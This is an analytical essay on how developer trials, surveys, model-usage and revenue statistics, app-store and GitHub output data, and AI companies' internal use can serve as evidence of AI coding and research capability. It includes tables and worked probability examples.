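METR began a second trial in August 2025, after more developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

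| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Follow-up, new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR's wording makes the direction of these results easy to misread. METR calculates the change as the time with AI divided by the time without it, minus one, so a negative number means that AI saved time. But it describes the returning developers' result as "a speedup of -18%", which sounds like a slowdown. *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of research on AI-assisted programming, may have read it that way. It describes the original group's result as essentially unchanged, which would be true only if −18% meant a slowdown.

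An 18% cut in time means working about 1.22 times as fast, compared with 0.84 times in the first trial. Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. The new recruits had a smaller estimated saving than the returning developers, even though some of them worked on smaller and newer projects, where METR's earlier analysis suggested that AI should help more. With only ten returning developers, chance could easily explain this. Another possible reason is that the tasks AI would have helped most were missing from the data.

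METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards the trial as only very weak evidence of how much. More developers were now refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The trial therefore tended to lose the people and tasks for which developers expected the largest gains.

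Some developers also didn't finish the tasks METR assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. People also often worked on something else while an agent ran, and weren't sure how much time to report. Counting the agent's running time would understate the time saved, while counting only a few minutes of prompting might overstate it.

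The cut in pay makes refusals harder to interpret. METR paid $50 an hour in the follow-up, a third of the original rate. A developer who needed at least $80 an hour to accept losing AI on half their tasks would have joined the first trial and declined the second, even if the tools hadn't changed. The lower rate also probably discouraged people whose time was worth more for reasons unrelated to AI. METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but it acknowledges that the pay cut probably contributed. Randomly assigning developers a rate of $50, $100 or $150 an hour would have shown how much the refusals depended on pay.

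### What refusing to work without AI shows

Refusing METR's offer is stronger evidence than praise in a survey because developers who refused gave up paid work on projects they had chosen themselves. Their refusal suggests that they valued the tool, but they may have valued it for comfort or habit as well as speed.

One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A ride is usually faster than walking, but it is also less tiring, so the comparison would make sense even to someone who cared only about effort. Measured time savings can also be misleading. If programmers lose some of their skill by relying on AI, they will take longer without it, and the measured saving will grow even though the model hasn't improved.

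As a hypothetical example, suppose that 40% of the developers whom AI speeds up would refuse to work without it, as would 20% of those who only find it pleasant. A refusal would then double the odds that AI speeds that developer up, raising a 50% probability to 67%. The first trial gives a reason not to assume a ratio much higher than two to one, since its participants sincerely believed in a gain that METR couldn't find.

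The increase in refusals is more informative than any single refusal. When METR was recruiting in early 2025, no developer raised concerns about losing access to AI, although one said afterwards that they would be unlikely to join again for that reason. Enjoyment of AI help could explain a steady rate of refusal more easily than a rising one. But the rise could also have other causes, since agents may have made programming more comfortable as well as faster, developers had another year to form habits, and the pay fell at the same time.

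Whether AI makes work faster or more comfortable matters less for inferring its ability than for measuring productivity. If someone refuses to give up AI because it spares them tedious work, it must be doing at least part of that work well enough for them to keep the results. Their refusal doesn't show how much of the task the AI could do alone.

The tasks developers withhold could help show why they withhold them. If they mainly want to save time, they should withhold long jobs that an agent can finish, like the 20-hour one. If they mainly want to avoid boredom, they should withhold short, repetitive jobs as well. METR could check by asking developers to list withheld tasks with time forecasts, then paying them enough to do some of those tasks without AI.

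### How much the withheld tasks could change the result

The missing tasks could make AI's overall effect much larger than the measured one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that developers withhold 40% of their work, measured by how long it would take without AI, and that AI would halve the time for it. The remaining 60% takes 4% less time, as it did for the new recruits. The overall saving is

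0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 4% = 22.4%

or about 22%. Nearly all of it comes from the withheld work, about which the trial has no measurements. Changing the two assumptions gives very different totals.

| Effect of AI on withheld work | 10% of work withheld | 20% withheld | 40% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% less time | 13% saved | 21% saved | 38% saved |
| 50% less time | 9% saved | 13% saved | 22% saved |
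| 12% less time | 5% saved | 6% saved | 7% saved |
| 19% more time | 2% saved | 1% lost | 5% lost |

In the 90% row, a 20-hour job takes two hours. The bottom row shows the result if developers were as wrong about the withheld tasks as they were about AI in early 2025.

METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least some work, not the share of work withheld. If 40% of developers each held back a quarter of their work, and everyone had the same amount to do, only 10% of the total would be missing. If AI halved the time for that work, the overall saving would be 9%. The calculation leaves out developers who refused to join, and including them could raise the saving further.

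The submitted tasks give some indication of what the withheld ones might be like. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a time saving of about 6% across METR's published data. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest, so developers seem somewhat able to predict where AI will help. If the withheld tasks were like the submitted ones with the highest expected gains, the 12% figure would be the most realistic.

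TFD also estimated that the overall saving would be about 20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing and the missing ones were near the upper end of the observed range. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large saving, including the one-hour threshold, and gave no confidence intervals. The estimate also can't account for withheld tasks unlike any in the data, and a 20-hour job that an agent can finish in two hours may well be such a task.

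The transcript estimates from METR (2026) probably err in the other direction, because they leave out work that people do without AI. The average effect on all of a developer's work probably lies between the two.

### What technical workers report

METR also surveyed people in technical jobs between February and April, and published the results in May 2026. It collected usable answers from 349 people. Academics and PhD students were the largest group, at 129, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. On average, the respondents had programmed for 12 years and had used AI agents for programming for seven months.

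Most previous surveys asked how much faster people worked. METR also asked how much more valuable people's work had become, to account for Cadillac tasks and other work that AI speeds up but hardly matters.

According to the Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?*, METR asked respondents three questions about how AI affected the value of their work. It asked how many people with the same skills but no AI a team would need to replace them, how many months equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and what fraction of their current value they could produce if the tools became unavailable. The median answers implied that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. The median multiplier for speed was 3.

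METR expected the figures for value to be lower than those for speed, but was surprised that the difference wasn't larger, given how many people seemed to be using AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who could produce half as much value in a month without AI should also need about two months without it to match last month's work, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers to these two questions.

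Gains in value are also hard to infer from gains in speed. METR had shown that the gain in value should lie between the speed gains on people's old and new tasks, but only if those people know how much AI helps with each task. The developers in the first trial didn't know this, and someone who overestimates AI's help may shift their time towards work where it gives them little benefit.

The median respondent to METR's survey claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That seems consistent with a large productivity gain, but nobody had to pay, and some answers exceeded the person's entire estimated salary. METR didn't know the salaries and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from each person's employer and location. Employees' valuations also aren't a good measure of productivity, because even if a worker's output doubled, most of the benefit would probably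 go to the employer. METR proposes taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that their answers have consequences.

People reported larger gains in value if they used AI more, had more experience with it, used Claude Code or Codex, or worked at startups. This could be because practice helps people draw out more of a model's ability, or because enthusiasts use AI more and rate it more highly. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group it studied. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the first trial and corrected their estimates, but they may have overcorrected or done different work from the other groups.

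METR's recruitment also favoured people with strong views. Only about 2% of those it emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. METR examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could see some of the work of two of them and was confident that they had overstated its value. Two others gave descriptions that seemed implausible. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

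Surveys inside AI companies have similar weaknesses. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic employees later estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

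### Where trials and self-reports agree and clash

Trials and surveys disagree most clearly about early 2025. Respondents to METR's survey later estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by about 1.3 in March 2025. Developers in the first trial had a similar impression at the time, but METR found that AI had slowed them down. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so its respondents weren't necessarily wrong. But their estimate closely matches a belief that METR tested and found mistaken, so their figure for 2026 needs independent support.

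One could try to correct the survey results for this error. Developers in the first trial believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which would mean they worked 1.25 times as fast. They actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents did the same, their median speed gain would fall from 3 to about 2. But nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size, and large gains may be easier to notice than small ones.

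Trials and surveys agree much better on how AI's benefit has changed than on how large it is. Between the first trial and the follow-up, the estimated speed with AI rose from 0.84 to 1.22 times the speed without it, a factor of 1.45. Survey respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, a factor of 1.54. These factors are close partly by luck, since the trials have wide intervals and speed is different from value. Still, people who misjudge how much AI helps them may be fairly good at noticing that it helps more than it used to, provided their bias stays about the same.

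METR's next trial, a pilot study in November 2026, measured such a change directly. It randomly assigned people to use one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone the same task of making a model-training program run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

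This design avoids two problems that had spoiled the follow-up, because nobody had to work without AI or could withhold a task. Random assignment should also spread users' habits and motives evenly between the models, so a difference in results is better evidence that the models differ in their ability to help. However, the result comes from a single task and doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. A program's running time is also easy to measure, so the advantage could be smaller on work that has to satisfy a project's maintainers.

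## Market and output statistics: switching, revenue and missing software

METR's pilot study randomly assigned which of two models people worked with. In the market, customers choose between models themselves, with their own money and for work they care about. Their choices may show which of two models does a job better, but they don't measure what either model can do in absolute terms. Statistics on revenue and new software cover many more people but are less directly tied to any particular task.

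### Switching between models

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies in one standard format, so switching models takes little work. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected daily token counts for 249 models there between January and April 2025 and looked at how these counts changed around three releases.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell as use of the new model rose. Use of leading models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta did not obviously change. Google's fast, cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was soon used more than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, but none of them lost usage when it arrived. Use of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was free but rationed at first, also grew without a visible loss to its rivals. Use of all three new models jumped, then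 levelled off within a few weeks. So if a model still has few users after two or three months, customers being slow to learn about it is a poor explanation, at least for the customers in this data.

Fradkin infers that the Claude release mostly replaced existing use, while the Gemini releases created new demand. New demand would be more interesting for hidden capabilities, because it suggests that people had found work that no earlier model did well enough at the price. But OpenRouter's total traffic grew from around 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion during the study, so a rival whose use stayed level lost about four-fifths of its share, and some of the customers it failed to gain may have gone to Gemini. Fradkin also notes that the comparison assumes nothing else important happened at the same time, such as a large app joining the marketplace.

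A switch reveals something about relative quality, and a simple inequality shows what. Let v₀ and v₁ be the monthly value to a customer of the old and new models' work, p₀ and p₁ what each costs, and s the cost of switching, spread over the months the customer expects to use the new model. The customer should switch if

v₁ − v₀ > p₁ − p₀ + s

Suppose a company pays $1,000 a month for the old model, and the new one would cost $1,500 a month plus $200 a month for retesting the company's software. If the company switches, it must expect the new model's work to be worth at least $700 a month more. If the new model instead cost $500 a month less than the old one, with the same retesting cost, the company might switch even if it expected the work to be worth up to $300 a month less.

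The inequality uses customers' expectations, which in the first week may come from an advertisement, so a switch that lasts is better evidence. Even a lasting switch is evidence only about the customers' own tasks, and both models could still be bad at those tasks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its customers even though it cost $3 per million tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark where Gemini scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths that benchmarks didn't measure, in which case its use would have revealed a hidden capability. He also gives brand and better integration with particular coding tools as possible explanations.

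Integration is the hardest of these to separate from ability. If a coding tool's makers wrote its instructions for Claude, Claude will do better work in that tool, and its users are right to prefer it. But Gemini might do equally good work with instructions written for it, in which case the users' choice would reflect an elicitation gap in Gemini rather than a lack of ability.

When an app's maker changes the default model, everyone who never opens the settings switches at once, so one decision looks like thousands of separate ones. Two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, together used about 546 billion tokens in one week of April 2025, perhaps 30% of OpenRouter's traffic, so a few such decisions could change the totals substantially.

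Offering a model anonymously removes the effect of its maker's reputation on people's choices. Both coding apps made substantial use of Optimus Alpha, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 offered under a name that didn't mention OpenAI. However, comparing its use with that of other models is only fair if they cost the same.

Both apps also used several models at once, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second. Fradkin takes this as a sign that different models suit different uses. That is plausible, and would mean a model with a small overall share could still be the best at something. However, the figures cover whole apps, so they would look the same if every user stuck to one model. Fradkin's data also leave out ChatGPT and the popular code editor Cursor, and come disproportionately from programming and role-playing apps.

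### Price and use across models

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of the same marketplace, covering 100 trillion tokens. The researchers, from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, saw the size, timing and cost of requests but not their text. When they compared each model's use with its average price, a model that was 10% cheaper had only about 0.5–0.7% more use. They infer that demand responds little to price and that quality often matters more than cost.

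The flat line doesn't show that customers care little about price. Suppose halving any model's price would double its use, but models that cost twice as much are better by enough to double their use at any given price. The two effects would cancel, and the line would be flat even though customers care a great deal about price. As Fradkin notes, measuring how customers respond to price requires seeing the same model's price change.

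Individual pairs of models are more informative than the line. Customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet about one and a half times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though they paid 13 times as much for it, an average of $1.96 per million tokens. They could have switched easily, so the extra spending is hard to explain unless many of them saw a difference in quality. A low price didn't help a model that people considered weak. Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, cost about a third as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and was used roughly one six-thousandth as much.

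A very capable model can get little use. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which cost about $35 per million tokens, was used about three times as much as Qwen 2 7B, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used about 2,800 times as much as GPT-5 Pro. A ranking by tokens would put GPT-5 Pro near the bottom, though it was one of the most capable models of 2025. It was new and very expensive, and most work doesn't need it. The original GPT-4 had a similar price and a similar amount of use. Aubakirova and colleagues say customers reserve GPT-4 for their most demanding tasks. But OpenAI had long offered better models for much less, so it's more likely that old software still calls GPT-4 because nobody has updated it.

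Aubakirova and colleagues also propose a direct way to find new abilities in usage data. They grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model and tracked how many came back. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month, far more than in later groups. The researchers call this pattern the "glass slipper" effect. They suggest that some users have a task that no model can yet do, try each new model on it, and stay with the first that succeeds. A loyal early group would then indicate when a class of work became feasible.

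That would be useful if true, because nobody would have to think of the task in advance. But according to the same account, these users build their systems around the model and find it hard to leave, so their loyalty could reflect a high s as easily as a high v₁. People who try a model in its first month are also likely to be heavier users than those who arrive later. The most extreme example in the data is GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that may have made some work affordable for the first time but was probably not the first model able to do it.

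Some users of DeepSeek's models left and returned a few months later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users had tried the alternatives and found them worse for their purposes. If so, their return is better evidence of the models' capability than the loyalty of users who never left, because those who returned went to the trouble of switching twice. But they may also have come back because DeepSeek's models were cheap.

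Free offers can change how people use a model even when its abilities stay the same. For most of 2025, programming often accounted for over 80% of the tokens used by xAI's models. In late November the share of other uses grew, just as some consumer apps began giving away access to an xAI model. Someone who saw only the usage figures might conclude that the model had learned to do new things.

Comparing tasks of different difficulty helps distinguish capability gains from the effects of publicity. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a study by Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi of Cursor use after the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Weekly messages to agents rose by 44%, with most of the increase in more complex tasks. Publicity alone wouldn't favour complex tasks, so this is fairly good evidence that the new models could do things their predecessors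 couldn't, or could do them more reliably.

### Revenue as a guide to capability

Customers spend money more carefully than tokens, which staff may use just to meet a target. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used revenue as one of three ways to predict when AI companies will develop what it calls an Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

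The method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The zero point and the size of a point are conventions, as with degrees Celsius. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

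The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If that continues, revenue R at a score of E will be

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

where R₀ and E₀ are today's values. Each additional point raises revenue by about 17%, and a year at Epoch's pace multiplies it by 8.6. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have on reaching the Automated Coder, and read off the date.

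The central assumption is that ability drives revenue exponentially and will keep doing so. Because both have risen steadily, they would fit each other well even if something else drove revenue, such as more data centres or better sales teams. A change in how fast ability rises provides a better test. Before September 2024 the best models were all older, non-reasoning models, for which Epoch gives a rate of 6 points a year. If the leading score was rising at that rate, revenue should have grown about 2.5-fold a year. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year for several years. This check is rough, because Anthropic was once small and could grow by taking customers from larger companies, but it suggests that ability wasn't the only cause.

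The forecasters don't fully trust the relation. They expect growth to slow, and their median estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year. Their model has the index rising 15 points a year, so that rate means a tenfold increase for every 18 to 21 points. They also warn that the method ignores the profit companies make on each request and the share of their computing power that serves customers.

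Several developments could end the link between revenue and ability completely. If three companies offered equally good models, competition could push prices down towards the cost of running them, and revenue might stall while ability kept rising. A company could also move its chips from serving customers to training, or keep its best model off the market. Revenue could also rise without any gain in ability. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post argued that this could happen because much of the revenue in 2026 came from companies' pilot projects and from computing deals financed by the sellers. The size of the economy is another limit. For the link to hold, a company earning $50 billion a year would have to earn $5 trillion after another 30 points, around a sixth of the US economy.

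The other two methods extrapolate METR's time horizons and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. All three produced similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. This only weakly supports the revenue method, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the trends come from the same few years of rapid growth. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but admit they may have been unconsciously biased. They give most weight to the speed-up, partly because it is clearer what value would correspond to an Automated Coder. For revenue, a commenter on the group's April forecast, *Q1 2026 timelines update*, suggested watching for when income from AI coding is about to overtake the combined pay of all software engineers.

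Revenue is better evidence that an AI system has some ability than of how much it has. Customers who renew large contracts year after year are probably getting work they can use. But total revenue doesn't show what that work is, and abilities that nobody can buy add nothing to it.

### How the question changes the answer

Surveys of businesses avoid some of these problems, but their results depend heavily on what counts as use. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The question originally covered only AI used to produce goods or services. When the Bureau broadened it to any business function, the share answering yes rose from about 10% to about 18%.

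A bakery that used a chatbot to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Joining the two series would show use rising by 80% in a few weeks, although firms had hardly changed what they did and the models hadn't suddenly improved. Changes over time are therefore informative only while the wording stays the same. The wording also affects claims that firms neglect capable systems, since 90% of firms were non-users under the narrow definition and 82% under the broad one. Even under the broad definition, a company with one employee experimenting with AI counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

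### The argument from missing software

In September 2025 the programmer Mike Judge used output statistics to argue that AI coding tools weren't delivering large productivity gains. Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, quotes his central question, "where is the flood of shovelware?" Shovelware is software made cheaply and in bulk. Judge reasoned that if many developers had become extraordinarily productive, there should be a flood of new apps, games and websites, but his charts didn't show one.

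Judge had also timed his own work. jmason.ie's *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025) quotes his finding that AI seemed to slow him down by a median of 21%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and he calculated that he would need another four months of data to establish even its direction. But he thought it was large enough to rule out a doubling of his speed. OSnews' *Vibecoding* went further and took his argument to mean that the tools don't work.

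This is an inference from a shortfall, so its strength depends on u, the chance that a flood would have been visible by then if the tools were as good as people claimed. The replies to Judge mostly give reasons to think u was low.

Searls objected that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when he thought the tools became worth using. The release dates support his objection. Anthropic offered Claude Code as a limited preview in February 2025 and made it widely available in May, while OpenAI's Codex first appeared in May. The charts ended before most programmers could have used either agent. Even developers with access didn't always use the tools. Searls had talked to a manager whose team could spend as much as it liked on Anthropic's models, but none of its developers had used the account in August.

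Searls also described a small piece of software he had just built with an agent. It took about three hours of his attention, and he estimated that it would have taken weeks by hand. He argued that one such project is enough to show that AI can do something new, regardless of the statistics. He is right about capability. METR found that programmers often misjudge how much time AI saves them, but such an error could hardly explain the difference between three hours and weeks. Judge's claim, however, was about the average effect on many developers, which can't be measured from one project.

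Searls added that he wouldn't have bothered to build the software without AI. Much software of this kind may never reach an app store, because its makers want it only for themselves or their colleagues. In terms of the five conditions for observing use, r is low.

Another reply is that programmers spend only part of their time writing code, so the rest of the work limits how much they can release. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, quotes the software writer Gergely Orosz as saying that typing speed was never the bottleneck. Dubach supports this with data from Faros AI, which sells software to engineering teams, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. Their average pull request was 154% larger, and reviews took 91% longer. If these figures are typical, AI could greatly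 speed up coding while the number of finished products barely changes.

### New apps after Judge's charts

The number of new apps has risen. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) counted 557,000 submissions to Apple's App Store in 2025, 24% more than in 2024 and the first meaningful increase since 2016. The Information, citing research firm Sensor Tower, reported a 30% rise to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026, developers published 235,800 new apps, up 84% from a year earlier.

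Sensor Tower's numbers also show that Judge's data ended before most of the rise in new apps. They imply about 128,000 new apps in the first quarter of 2025, compared with a quarterly average of around 115,000 in 2024. Over the rest of 2025, the quarterly average was about 157,000.

The Information names AI coding tools as the likely cause of the jump in new apps, and the timing fits. Appfigures lists the tools alongside proven ways of making money from apps and viral channels for promoting them. The longer history is a reason for some caution, because other things clearly affect the number of new apps, including how much money people expect to make from them. Appfigures counted a million new apps in 2016, when nobody had such tools, and new apps fell 48% between 2016 and 2024, by Sensor Tower's figures, though programmers had more AI help in 2024 than ever. Even after the jump, developers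 were publishing apps at an annual rate of about 943,000 in the first quarter of 2026, slightly below Appfigures' count for 2016.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on what happens between writing code and releasing it. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's internal records to see when some of them adopted AI tools. They compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, rather than with an apparent non-user from the same time, because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

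The study separates autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, from agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The effects below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
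| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The study's headline figures are the totals of each row. Someone who adopts all three kinds of tool makes about 180% more commits but only about 30% more releases. The comparison is slightly unfair because agents that work alone can't publish releases, so they add only to the commit figure. Without them, commits rise by 145%, still nearly five times the increase in releases.

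Most of the gain in releases from agents that work alongside developers seems to come from Claude Code, which raised releases by 29%. The estimates for the equivalent agents from GitHub and OpenAI were close to zero, though uncertain. Claude Code may have been a better tool, or its users may have been more inclined to finish projects.

Developers chose when to start using these tools. If someone adopted an agent on the day they began a big project, the project would produce much of the apparent effect. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to tools without AI. Activity jumped after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro or began using Docker, a tool for packaging software, but most of the jump disappeared within about five weeks. In the long run, GitHub Pro had no effect on commits and Docker raised them by 23%, compared with 109% for the agents. So there is probably some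 bias, but not enough to explain the result. Agents also write wordier code, which inflates the top rows of the table more than the bottom ones.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. In its standard form, with both inputs measured relative to their level before AI, the output Y of a stage is

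Y = (0.75 × X^(−3) + 0.25 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where X is what arrives from the previous stage and H is human effort. The exponent of −3 follows from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for people's attention. If X became infinite while H stayed at 1, Y would be only 1.59. Unlimited code would raise the next stage by at most 59%.

The limit tightens each time the formula is applied. Over the five steps from lines of code to releases, autocomplete's 228% increase in code becomes a 9.1% increase in releases, close to the 10% in the data. An infinite increase in code would raise releases by 9.5%. In this model, someone looking only at releases could therefore barely distinguish a tool that triples the amount of code from one that writes unlimited code.

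This is the strongest form of the bottleneck reply to Judge, but it depends on a very simplified model. The researchers chose its two parameters to fit the autocomplete figures and don't claim to have identified how software is really made. Agents that work alongside the developer also increase the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than the model predicts from the extra code alone. For agents that work alone, the model is about right on commits but predicts far too few pull requests. The model probably underpredicts because agents do more than write code. As they take over review and testing, releases should depend more on what they can do.

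### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. On Google Play, a long decline in new apps stopped and partly reversed. SourceForge, an older desktop software site whose developers probably use AI less, showed no acceleration.

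The additional apps brought no visible increase in use. In the three largest marketplaces, the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

The researchers conclude that the extra apps aren't reaching people in meaningful numbers. They also reject the idea that more people are finding niche apps that suit them better, because the share of apps with even a small audience has fallen.

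But the number of new apps with at least ten ratings may still have risen, even though their share fell. If the two shares for iPhone apps applied to Sensor Tower's counts for the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, that number would have risen from about 27,000 to about 33,000 a quarter, or by roughly 23%. This is far less than the 84% rise in new apps.

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat totals but can't distinguish between them with their data. The additional apps may be worse, because AI makes it easy to publish an app without testing it or finding out what people want. Or the apps may be as good as before, but there are too many for all of them to rank well in search or get users' attention. Only the first explanation bears on AI ability, and even then the apps might be worse because people published an agent's first draft.

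Demirer and colleagues also cite Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. The increase may have come earlier and been larger than in software because authors can publish a book there without a colleague's review or a working test.

### How long a shortfall stays informative

A shortfall in output becomes stronger evidence the longer it lasts, provided the tools stay the same. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the claim that current coding tools make developers much more productive. If the claim is true, there might be a 10% chance that output statistics would rise noticeably within two months and a 70% chance that they would within a year. If it is false, there might be a 5% chance of a similar rise for other reasons over either period. The claim's probability then falls to about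 49% if the statistics are still flat after two months, and to 24% if they are still flat after a year.

AI tools change within a year, so by the time flat output charts are informative about the models in use, companies have replaced those models. The delay between a tool's release and a rise in output seems to have been six months to a year in this case. Claude Code became widely available in May 2025, and the 84% jump in new apps came in the first quarter of 2026. Releases also lag in the GitHub data, building up gradually after developers adopt an agent, whereas commits rise within weeks.

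If tools take six months to affect the data, charts that end in April 2025 reflect the tools of autumn 2024. Judge was probably right about those tools, and METR's first trial, which found a slowdown with early-2025 models, is consistent with his view. But his charts provided almost no evidence about the agents on sale when he published in September 2025. People who repeat the argument should therefore apply it only to tools released early enough to affect the data.

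Measures closer to the work show changes sooner. Commits would have been a better place to look for an early effect than new apps, and the number of messages sent to agents would have been better still. But these measures are also easier to inflate and less closely tied to anything of value.

Sceptics can now point to the flat download figures as the shortfall. But the data run only to early 2026, about a year after the first widely used coding agents, and they count just three months of use for each app. If users are merely slow to discover new apps, those released in 2025 should gain more users in their second year than earlier apps did at the same age, which won't happen if the apps are poor. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat however good the software becomes, and waiting for more data would not resolve that possibility.

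## AI companies' own use as evidence of research ability

App store data can't show whether an AI system speeds up AI research, and this is hard to measure with tests too. Research at an AI company can take months and involve confidential code, and much of the skill is in choosing which experiments to run with limited computing power. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect other work, such as coming up with research ideas.

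AI companies' safety policies nevertheless depend on this ability. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at AI that fits two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much, relative to 2024, as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

AI companies' own staff are the people most likely to find a model's hidden research ability, partly because they get new models first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Staff also know how to get good work out of a model, and their employers gain a lot from faster research.

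Each of the five conditions for observing use is therefore more likely to hold. Raising the probability of each from 80% to 95% raises the chance of seeing a capable system used from 33% to 77%. If people would use an incapable system 5% of the time, seeing no use then lowers the probability that the system has the ability from 50% to 19%, rather than to 41%.

This reasoning works best for observers inside the company, since outsiders see only what the company publishes. It also works better for coding than for choosing research directions. An engineer can run a program in a minute, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. Researchers therefore have reason to make that choice themselves, even if a model would choose well.

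### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company was merging into production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The tracing has gaps, and the other lines include automatically generated code, so people typed only part of the remainder. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

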